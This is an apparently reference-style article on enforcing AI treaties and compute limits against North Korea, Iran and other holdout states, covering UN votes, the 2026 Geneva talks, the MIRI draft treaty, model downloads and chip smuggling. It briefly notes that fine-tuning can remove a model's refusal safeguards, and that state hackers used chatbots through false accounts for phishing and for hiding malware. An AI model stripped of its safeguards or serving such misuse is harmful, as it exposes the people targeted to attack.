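# Enforcing international AI rules against North Korea, Iran and other non-cooperative states

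## Which AI rules exist, and whom they bind

Enforcing international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) against non-cooperative states is a question of arms control and international law about what other governments can do when a state stays out of a rule, breaks it after joining, withdraws from it, or refuses to let anyone check its compliance. North Korea and Iran are the usual test cases because both have been at odds with nuclear inspectors for decades and are under heavy sanctions, but they are not the only hard cases. When the United Nations General Assembly voted on three texts about military AI in December 2025, Russia and the United States opposed all three, while Iran abstained on at least two.

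Rules on AI could cover different things. Many governments want limits on weapons that pick and attack targets without a person deciding. Some want a guarantee that humans keep control of nuclear weapons. Some researchers want to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people, because they doubt that anyone could control it. A treaty on any of these would bind only the states that consent to it, and the states that worry others most tend to have the least reason to consent.

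### Consent and the veto

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the basic law on whom a treaty binds. A party is a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a third state, or non-party, and under Article 34 a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for it without its consent. Signing is usually not enough, because most treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, that is, formally confirms its consent. Iran signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, and North Korea never joined. Article 34 still protects both, because courts and governments treat it as customary law, meaning a rule that binds states because states generally follow it and regard it as law.

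If nearly all states came to treat some limit on AI as law, it could become customary law and bind even a state that never joined the treaty, though custom forms slowly. But a state that objects openly and consistently while the custom is forming can escape it, so voting against a non-binding resolution may have some legal value for that state.

The UN Security Council offers a faster way to bind states. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every UN member has agreed in advance to carry out the decisions of this fifteen-member body. Under Chapter VII, once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists (Article 39), it can order measures short of force, such as trade bans (Article 41), or authorise force (Article 42). North Korea and Iran are both UN members, so a Chapter VII decision binds them even if they object, and the Council has passed such decisions against both over their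 nuclear programmes. The Council can also bind all states at once, without ratification. Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, obliges them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could in principle order every state to control sales of AI chips. The Council has debated AI several times but has adopted no Chapter VII resolution on it.

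Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision of substance needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it. In May 2022 thirteen of the fifteen members voted for new sanctions on North Korea, but China and Russia vetoed them. The veto matters even more for AI, because the two leading countries in the field, the United States and China, both hold one. The Council can therefore bind North Korea to an AI rule only if no permanent member votes against it, and it can never bind a permanent member against that member's will.

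### What states have signed, voted on and said

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened the first legally binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Its Framework Convention on AI obliges parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. Parties report to a joint conference and set up their own domestic oversight, but there are no foreign inspections. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. North Korea, Iran, China and Russia took no part in the drafting and did not sign. Even if North Korea signed, little would change, because the convention does not cover national defence.

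The only international rules on military AI are political declarations, which are not binding and whose compliance nobody checks. The United States launched one in 2023, and more than fifty states endorsed it, though not China or Russia. A separate series of summits produced a call to action in The Hague in 2023, which the United States and China supported, and a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, which China declined to endorse. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them. Neither North Korea nor Iran has endorsed any of these texts.

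General Assembly resolutions are also only recommendations and have no mechanism for verifying compliance, but they leave a public record of which countries object. The United Nations published how countries voted in a 2023 committee vote on autonomous weapons. Its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists how they voted in the three votes of December 2025.

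| Text | For / against / abstaining | North Korea | Iran | Large powers not in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164 / 5 / 8 | abstained | abstained | Russia and India against; China abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 / 6 / 7 | against | abstained | Russia and United States against; China abstained |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167 / 5 / 5 | against | abstained | Russia and United States against |
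| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | 118 / 9 / 44 | against | not among the nine opponents | Russia, United States, United Kingdom and France against |

None of these texts would have required much of a government. The one on the military domain convened informal exchanges in Geneva. The UN General Assembly's three-page *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) encouraged more talks and asked the states discussing the subject to finish a list of elements for a possible instrument. In two years, North Korea went from abstaining on such a text to voting against one. The United States moved further, from support in 2023 to opposition.

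The nuclear resolution is the most legally interesting of the four because in it the Assembly demanded something specific: that humans keep control and oversight of the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* called it and the military-domain text "pioneering efforts". But six of the nine nuclear-armed states (Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea) voted against it. Customary law on nuclear weapons can hardly form while most of the states that have them object.

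Opposition also depends on who proposes the text. On 25 November 2026 another UN committee approved Russia's draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies, and the European Union objected that it tried to steer a separate UN process before the real discussion had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural.

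### The Geneva talks of 2026

The closest thing to a treaty negotiation on military AI takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so each has a veto in practice. In early September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. A review conference in Geneva in November was supposed to take the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules.

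Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for such a treaty, followed the drafting closely. According to his account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority still backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part of that plan was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording that has not been agreed. During the last night the majority gave up "protocol" and accepted "an instrument", which might or might not be binding. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia would accept neither, and both had been removed by half past three.

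The conference ended with a decision to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that the new deadline is 2028 and that states did not commit to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a significant achievement, but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half empty.

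Accounts differ on how far the United States was responsible for this. Løvold blames both powers. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, attributes most of the obstruction to Russia and cites diplomats who thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. The United States still would not accept a binding treaty. By the same account, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany also preferred something non-binding.

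Bot Mutiny lists Iran and China among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol. But neither Iran nor North Korea has joined the parent convention, and a protocol binds only the states that separately accept it, so Iran could support one in Geneva without taking on any duty. Still, it was Russia, with American help, that stopped a binding AI rule in 2026, not Iran or North Korea, the two states that discussions of enforcement usually start with.

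### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also held direct talks, but almost nothing from those talks is in writing. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that after a summit that month the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries would keep AI "always under human control".

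The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. International law recognises unwritten agreements, but only where both sides meant to bind themselves, and the two governments have not published the same description of what they said. No one has a mandate to check compliance. North Korea and Iran took no part in the talks, and an understanding between two other states does not bind them.

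### Compute, and the limits in the MIRI draft

Precise rules on AI depend on some technical terms. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train a model by running it on huge quantities of data and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation for each answer. Both training and inference need specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Compute is often measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, and an "H100-equivalent" is a quantity of chips with the processing speed of one H100. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total number of FLOP in a training run measures its size. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model.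 Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download this "open-weight" model and run it on their own machines, after which nobody can recall it.

None of the treaties, declarations and resolutions described above sets numerical limits. The most detailed proposal that does so comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty based on limits on training and chips. MIRI's *Summary* adds a separate limit on post-training, the further training of an existing model.

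| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Training | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Training | below 10^22 FLOP | free |
| Post-training | above 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| Holding chips together in one place | more than 16 H100-equivalents | allowed only in monitored facilities |

The chip rule would require owners to move their clusters to sites that inspectors can watch, not just declare them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory has.

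The chip limit helps enforce the training limits, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps half of that, so sixteen chips would perform about 8 × 10^15. At that speed, a run reaches 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but needs about four years to reach 10^24. Someone just under the chip limit could therefore pass the monitoring threshold unnoticed within a month, but would probably give up long before reaching the banned level. Linking many small clusters together would get around this, but the draft also restricts research on such distributed training.

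The limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, both above the limits. Both models are open-weight. The draft bans new training but would let people keep using existing models, so it would not take capabilities away from a hostile state that has already downloaded a copy.

Fixed compute thresholds also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and would then fall below the monitoring threshold. They concede that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this trend, and that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. The falling need for compute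 is one of three reasons they give for restricting AI research as well as chips. The others are that a single discovery can bring years of progress at once, with little warning, and that a different way of building AI might need far less compute. They grant that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but think it necessary here.

No government backs the draft, and its writers say the political will does not exist. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would be in charge and decide unanimously. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run in the monitored range. The draft provides for export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force against states that stay outside.

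### Four ways of not cooperating

How much a rule's supporters can lawfully demand of an uncooperative state depends on what that state has done, and different cases are easy to confuse.

A state can lawfully stay out of a treaty. Israel never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have given up nuclear weapons and opened their nuclear facilities to inspection. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 145 to 6 to reaffirm the importance of Israel's joining and placing all its nuclear facilities under inspection, according to the United Nations. Israel voted no, and treaty law does not require it to do either.

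When a state breaks a treaty it has joined, the other parties have a legal grievance, but they can act on it only if they find out. The Soviet Union was a founding party to the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors. Other governments had suspicions for years but got a clear picture only when scientists from the programme defected. Moscow admitted to the programme in 1992.

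Withdrawing is usually lawful too, if the state gives the notice the treaty requires. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, requires three months' notice. MIRI proposes twelve, during which the departing state would have to cooperate while the other parties make sure it keeps no capacity to build superintelligence. A government that is leaving in order to build superintelligence seems unlikely to cooperate for a year.

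The remaining case is supplier states, whose firms make or resell what others need. A supplier may keep every promise about its own conduct and still fail to stop its companies from equipping others. In the 1980s, before the treaty banning chemical weapons existed, the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The government in Bonn had intelligence warnings for years but did little until the affair became public around the start of 1989.

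AI depends on a few key suppliers. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. North Korea and Iran make nothing comparable, so any advanced AI chip in either country was once held by a company that another government could have supervised.

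## How AI reaches North Korea and Iran

Supervising chip companies would stop only part of the AI that reaches North Korea and Iran, because a government can also get AI by writing its own software, downloading a model that someone else trained, using a foreign company's service under a false name, or buying a finished product such as a spy satellite. Smuggled and older chips are another route, but perhaps not the most important one. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, so claims about a system that appear only in state media are less reliable than evidence from outsiders.

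### Home-built systems

North Korean researchers have worked on AI since the 1990s, and in 1998 they produced Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go. *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research*, a survey by 38 North, a think tank that monitors the country, lists later developments. The government set up an AI institute in 2013, Kim Il Sung University opened a centre for work such as speech and text recognition in 2014, and many other universities added AI programmes from 2018. One company says the two mobile phones it launched in 2020 recognise faces, voices and fingerprints. Another says its security cameras run on neural networks, the software behind most modern AI. The evidence for both products is the sellers' own publicity.

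The survey also describes a 2022 military study in which two North Korean researchers trained a program to play a war game by reinforcement learning: the program tries different moves and learns which ones earn a reward. The reward had three parts: winning the battle, the share of the program's shells that hit the enemy, and how much of the battle it survived. 38 North infers from the use of shells that the researchers had small artillery fights in mind, and calls the simulations embryonic. Publication in a journal does not show that any army unit uses them.

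North Korean researchers publish little abroad. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 publications from 2017 to 2023 that may have involved AI, which put the country 145th in the world. China had about 860,000. The count leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, and the number of papers is a poor measure of ability.

The boldest claims concern weapons. In March 2025 North Korean state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones that use AI, and North Korea says it has also tested AI-guided cruise missiles. State media published photographs of drones hitting their targets, but the photographs cannot show whether AI, a preset course or a person with a remote control steered them. The drone claim is still fairly easy to believe because the hardware is small and cheap. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence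 service reported finding an Nvidia Jetson, a palm-sized computer sold for robots, inside a Russian drone that could pick out targets by itself.

Iran has a much larger research base than North Korea, and its universities publish openly. In March 2025 the government showed a prototype of a national AI platform, and the vice-president for science, Hossein Afshin, said the platform would keep working even if Iran lost its connection to the internet. Iranian commanders said in 2023 that the Abu Mahdi naval cruise missile uses AI to plan its route.

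### Downloaded models

The most advanced AI system that North Korea has shown in public was probably built on a foreign model. The system, a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, was shown at an exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026 and answers questions on science and technology in Korean or English. Kim Il Sung University built it with a local software company, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), a Reuters report on 38 North's analysis of television footage. 38 North doubts that North Koreans developed the underlying model entirely by themselves and thinks they more likely started from an open-weight American or Chinese model, possibly Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The developers did not disclose what hardware the chatbot runs on. 38 North added that the country's lack of large data centres could make it hard to deploy the most advanced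 models.

The footage shows that North Korea has a working chatbot, or at least a convincing demonstration of one, but not where the model came from or how good its answers are.

In Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026), Kim Min-jung, a researcher at South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, argues that export controls may keep the best chips out of North Korea, but a published model can carry the product of tens of thousands of chips across the border "in a single file". Training a large language model from scratch typically takes that many advanced chips, she says, but since 2023 Meta, Google, Alibaba and others have published models that are already trained. Someone who downloads one needs only to train it a little further on their own language and data, which Kim says "just a few older-generation chips"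 can handle.

The size of these files supports her point. The largest version of Google's Gemma 3 has 27 billion parameters. Stored at four bits each, a common form of compression, they take up about 14 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick or in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. The model needs no internet connection to run.

North Korean scientists have some ability to build models of this kind themselves. Radio Free Asia reports that in June 2026 researchers at the State Academy of Sciences described a scaled-down model with the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They had trained it on Korean text and put it into a system for reading handwriting. Copying a published design is different from downloading a model's weights, and Kim Min-jung does not treat the paper as proof that North Korea downloaded any.

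At least two Iranian groups have built AI models on foreign weights and said so when they published the results. Researchers at the University of Tehran built PersianMind, a Persian-English model, on Meta's Llama 2, and the company Part AI built its Dorna model on Llama 3. A state that calls its AI domestic may therefore have done only the last stage of the work itself.

Whoever holds a model's weights also controls its safeguards. Fountain of Wisdom seems to have a separate program that screens questions before they reach the model, and *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes an on-screen warning against "socio-political content or uncultured questions". The same access would let North Korean engineers remove safeguards. A modest amount of further training can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the original developer would not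 know.

Open-weight models are the largest of the five enforcement gaps. Customs officers have nothing to intercept, and there is no account to close. A ban on publishing weights would cover only future models, and some models already released are capable and recent. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that performed nearly as well as the best from OpenAI and Anthropic when it came out. The largest open models need powerful hardware, so access to chips still matters.

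### Hosted services and false accounts

Developers that keep their model weights secret can choose their customers. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in North Korea or Iran, so users there need an account that appears to belong to someone elsewhere.

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts used by state-linked hacking groups, including North Korea's Emerald Sleet and Iran's Crimson Sandstorm. The North Koreans had looked up experts on defence in Asia, asked for help with simple code, and drafted text that could be used for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). The Iranians had also sought help with code and phishing, and with hiding malicious software from detection. This evidence is better than a government's announcement because the companies could read what the users had typed, though they also chose what to publish.

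Jung (2025), in *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*, describes a propaganda video released soon after OpenAI had banned more North Korean accounts. In it, members of an AI institute at Kim Il Sung University study a program called "GPT-4 Real Case: Writing", which shows that they were learning about ChatGPT, but perhaps nothing more. According to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*, the institute later announced a "high goal" of using GPT technology to replace intellectual labour, but it has not shown that it is close to achieving this.

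AI probably helps North Korea most with hacking today. Harrison Dupré reports that the country's hackers are believed to have used AI in a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Outsiders can't easily judge how much AI contributed, because these hackers were already very skilled and had stolen large sums before chatbots existed.

A state can also use false accounts to get computing power. 38 North pointed out that cloud companies rent out advanced Nvidia chips remotely, so a customer can train a model on hardware that never leaves the United States or Europe. Export controls on goods do little to prevent this unless the cloud company checks who its customers are.

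Hosted services give a supplier more control than any other route, because the company can monitor how people use its model and cut them off. However, a user who loses an account can switch to a downloaded model. That model may be somewhat worse, but nobody monitors how they use it.

### Smuggled and older chips

There is less evidence about hardware. HRF's newsletter covers a 2026 report that found possible North Korean advances in AI for surveillance "despite an apparent lack of ability to acquire advanced AI chips". Smugglers do trade in such chips. Fortune (2026) describes a US case in which a businessman allegedly sought partners to move banned Nvidia chips to buyers in China. A broker who can hide the real buyer from Nvidia could also do so for other customers.

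The absence of large data centres in North Korea is some evidence that it has no large clusters of AI chips, but very little evidence that it has no small ones. Sixteen AI chips fit into two servers, and electronics shops across Asia sell gaming cards that can run a compressed open-weight model.

### The Jilin-1 satellite

Iran seems to have gained more from buying a finished system, the imaging satellite TEE-01B, than from anything it built. A Chinese rocket launched the satellite on 6 June 2024. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, found that a Beijing export broker, The Earth Eye, had commissioned it and that Chang Guang Satellite Technology had built it. Chang Guang operates Jilin-1, the world's largest commercial network of satellites that can show details less than a metre across.

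In September 2024 Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the force in charge of the country's missiles, reportedly agreed to pay about $36.6 million for control of a satellite. *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026) traces the figure to leaked Iranian military documents that the Financial Times reported in April 2026. According to Army Recognition, the price covered the satellite, its launch, mission software and long-term support, and Iran took control only once the satellite was in orbit. The Guards could also use ground stations belonging to Emposat, a Beijing company, as Taipei Times (2026) reported from a Reuters story. The satellite photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia on 13, 14 and 15 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States. On 14 March President Trump confirmed that American planes at the base had been hit.

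Reuters could not verify the leak, and China denied the report. The United States nonetheless imposed sanctions on both Chinese companies on 8 May. The US Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses The Earth Eye of providing images to Iran during the war and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied bases at Iran's request. It does not mention the sale of a satellite, so it supports the leak's general story more than its details.

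*CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team of mostly Chang Guang employees, describes an AI system for interpreting Jilin-1 pictures. The team trained its five models, which have 2.1 billion parameters in total, on 15 million images without labelling them by hand. The models learned by matching different crops of one picture, matching pictures of the same place in different seasons, and working out the content of hidden patches. Users can then adapt them to tasks such as recognising objects or finding changes between two photographs, both of which would help someone watch an air base.

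The training ran on sixteen Nvidia A800s, a chip Nvidia designed for China after the United States restricted sales of its better ones in 2022. Nobody has shown that Iran used the model, although the story quickly became one about American chips helping Iran to hit American bases after the American broadcaster CNBC reported the connection in December 2026. CNBC itself said it was unclear whether anyone had used the model on the images connected with the attacks, and The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) concluded that the available records do not establish that Iran used it. Iran could have done so, since the paper came out in July 2025, eight months before the strikes, and its writers promised to publish the weights.

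Nvidia replied that it had delivered A800s to Chinese customers in line with American export rules and had stopped selling them in 2023. The rules in 2022 and 2023 allowed commercial sales but not sales to military bodies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia çiplerinin İran'ın ABD üslerine saldırılarıyla ilişkilendirilen uydu sisteminde kullanıldığı iddiası*. The date Chang Guang got its sixteen A800s does not seem to be public. Stephen N R found no evidence that Nvidia knowingly supplied Iran. At a Senate hearing that week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called knowing the end users "a very complicated problem". If Nvidia's account is right, the chips could have reached Chang Guang without anyone breaking a rule.

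Some analysts think AI helped Iran's targeting anyway. In *The War Above the War*, Kasapoğlu observes that by March 2026 Iran was firing less but choosing its targets better. It damaged a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar and, reportedly, a radar plane parked at Prince Sultan Air Base. He takes this as a sign that Iran had outside satellite images and "artificial intelligence–enabled support". The case for satellite images is fairly strong, but the case for AI is weaker because the radar in Qatar does not move and a trained person can spot a parked radar plane in a recent photograph by the large disc on its back. AI would be more useful for searching thousands of images quickly, and the pattern of strikes cannot show whether Iran did that.

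Iran may not have needed the satellite for some of this, since anyone who reads a company's published analysis benefits from its chips, model and staff for free. Kari Bingen, an analyst quoted by The Washington Times, describes MizarVision as a Chinese AI company that publicly showed how it could track American forces from satellite images. The United States also sanctioned MizarVision in May, for publishing such images during the war.

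### What sixteen chips can and cannot do

The CGEarthEye project is useful for testing a limit on compute, because the paper gives both the number of chips and the time. At the precision common in training, an A800 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. Real jobs fall short of the maximum, so suppose the researchers got 40% of it. Sixteen chips then do

16 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^15 operations a second,

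or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A800, so the whole cluster equals about five H100s, less than a third of the number that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

Yi and colleagues report that "the experiment" took 150 days. If the chips ran continuously, they performed 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, above the draft's approval threshold of 10^22. The true figure is probably lower, since the 150 days may include tests and interruptions. The 150 days also cover five separate models. If the compute was divided roughly in proportion to model size, only the largest model, at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, would have needed approval.

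The table compares this with other jobs. Its figure for adapting a language model uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word).

| Job | FLOP | Time on sixteen A800s |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model with 8 billion parameters, using a billion tokens of new text | 5 × 10^19 | 7 hours |
| Reaching MIRI's threshold for approval | 10^22 | 58 days |
| Training all five CGEarthEye models, at most | 2.6 × 10^22 | 150 days |
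| Reaching the level MIRI would ban | 10^24 | 16 years |
| Training DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 63 years |

Sixteen A800s can run a large general model, though they are far too few to train one. Training DeepSeek-R1 on them would take 63 years. But R1's published weights take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits in the chips' combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes, so a government with this cluster could start using the model soon after downloading it.

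A compute limit is therefore suited to stopping a state from training frontier models, the most capable of the day. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, an amount that would require about 93,000 A800s running for 100 days. Neither North Korea nor Iran is known to have close to that much computing power. But MIRI's ban begins much lower, at 10^24 FLOP, which would require only about 250 A800s running for a year. That many chips could fit in one large room, which someone would have to find for the limit to work at this level.

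The military uses in this section need far less computing power. One small computer can steer a drone, and a few chips can run a downloaded model for a hacking team. A Chinese firm can build a tool for finding aircraft in satellite photographs with a cluster that the MIRI draft would let it keep in an ordinary office. A limit low enough to cover all these uses would also apply to gaming cards and robot parts, which inspectors would have to look for in every country.

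A limit on frontier training would affect North Korea and Iran indirectly, even if neither signed it. The models they download come from laboratories in the United States and China. If those laboratories stopped training more capable models, nobody would have better ones to publish, and North Korea and Iran would have to work with what they already have.

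## What makes a state comply with a rule it dislikes

A limit on frontier training would work only if the United States and China complied, and a limit on smaller clusters would also require North Korea and Iran to comply. No world police force can compel any of them. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about why states mostly obey treaties anyway. Some think a state that breaches a treaty usually needs help or dialogue, while others think a demanding treaty needs penalties.

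### Help or punishment

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue for helping states comply, because they think states seldom break treaties on purpose. A government need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests. Once it has signed, its officials tend to follow the rule out of routine, because they have no time to keep reassessing whether each obligation still serves its interests. Most states also accept that they ought to keep their agreements. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove that states generally comply, because there is no sensible way to count compliance. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, but it is unclear how much weight to give the fact that it never invaded Turkey.

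"On Compliance" traces many apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time that big changes take. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported how much they used. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. The paper therefore recommends better ways of settling disputes, aid, more openness, and a long argument in which a suspect state has to keep explaining itself. When its excuses run out, the state must either conform or openly defy the rule.

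The Soviet Union agreed to remove a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, after years of American complaints that it broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outward, and this one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach. The complaints were not the only pressure, because Washington had also tied the matter to progress on future arms agreements.

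In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but argue that this does not show punishment is unnecessary. States choose their treaties, and they avoid ones they expect to break. The paper compares this to a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes at concerts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when those orchestras may simply have picked easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For example, the first US–Soviet agreement limiting strategic missiles, in 1972, mostly froze launcher numbers at existing levels, so complying was easy.

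In one model of a trade treaty, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the treaty gets deeper. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by going back to high tariffs for a while. The threat of two rounds of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general rule is that a cheat must lose at least as much from punishment as it could gain by cheating, regardless of how much harm the victim suffered.

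Ambiguity and incapacity cannot explain every violation. The naval treaties between the world wars limited the size of warships, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, too large a difference to result from misreading a treaty.

Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international rule limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but it had little success because discharges were hard to observe. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes stress that the tanks were easy to check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right. The case also suggests that rules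 about equipment, such as a limit on chips, work better than rules about what people do with it.

### When a state openly refuses

Ambiguity cannot explain noncompliance by a government that votes against a rule and says why, and incapacity explains little of it. Chayes and Chayes themselves observe that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Any state can also refrain from a huge training run. Incapacity better explains failures by supplier states. Iraq bought from firms in the United States and West Germany for its nuclear weapons programme, even though those countries' governments were presumably among the best at controlling exports. A small trading country with few customs officers might need help to stop a shipment of chips.

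The Chayeses count North Korea among the successes of diplomatic pressure because it accepted nuclear inspections in 1992. But in March 1993, around the time their article came out, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision in June, then left the treaty a decade later. The Chayeses accept coercion in "egregious cases", so this does not refute them. But it does mean that their method is of little use with the states discussed here, except to establish that a case is egregious.

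Chayes and Chayes think that most parties to a treaty keep complying as long as it still benefits them, even when a few do not comply, but that a flagrant breach by a major player could make the treaty collapse. A ban on frontier training could probably survive without North Korea, but hardly without China or the United States.

By Downs and colleagues' idea of depth, a ban on training frontier models would be shallow for North Korea but very deep for the United States and China. As far as anyone knows, North Korea cannot train such a model, so the ban would change almost nothing it does today. A rule that made it admit foreign inspectors or give up AI for hacking and drones would be deep. North Korea is also harder to punish, because punishment in the tariff model means withdrawing cooperation, and it has little cooperation to lose.

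### A simple condition for compliance

These arguments fit into a rough formula. A state complies when

d × f × L + B ≥ G

where d is the chance that others detect a breach, f is the chance that punishment follows detection, L is the loss if punished, B is the benefit of staying in, and G is the gain from breaking the rule. The idea is older than either camp. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, examined the likelihood that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains.

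The table works through an example with G = 10. The numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured them for an AI treaty.

| Case | d | f | L | B | d × f × L + B | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.25 | 30 | 0 | 4.5 | no |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.25 | 30 | 0 | 7.5 | no |
| Punishment more likely | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30 | 0 | 10.8 | yes |
| Penalty doubled | 0.6 | 0.25 | 60 | 0 | 9 | no |
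| Reward for staying in | 0.6 | 0.25 | 30 | 6 | 10.5 | yes |

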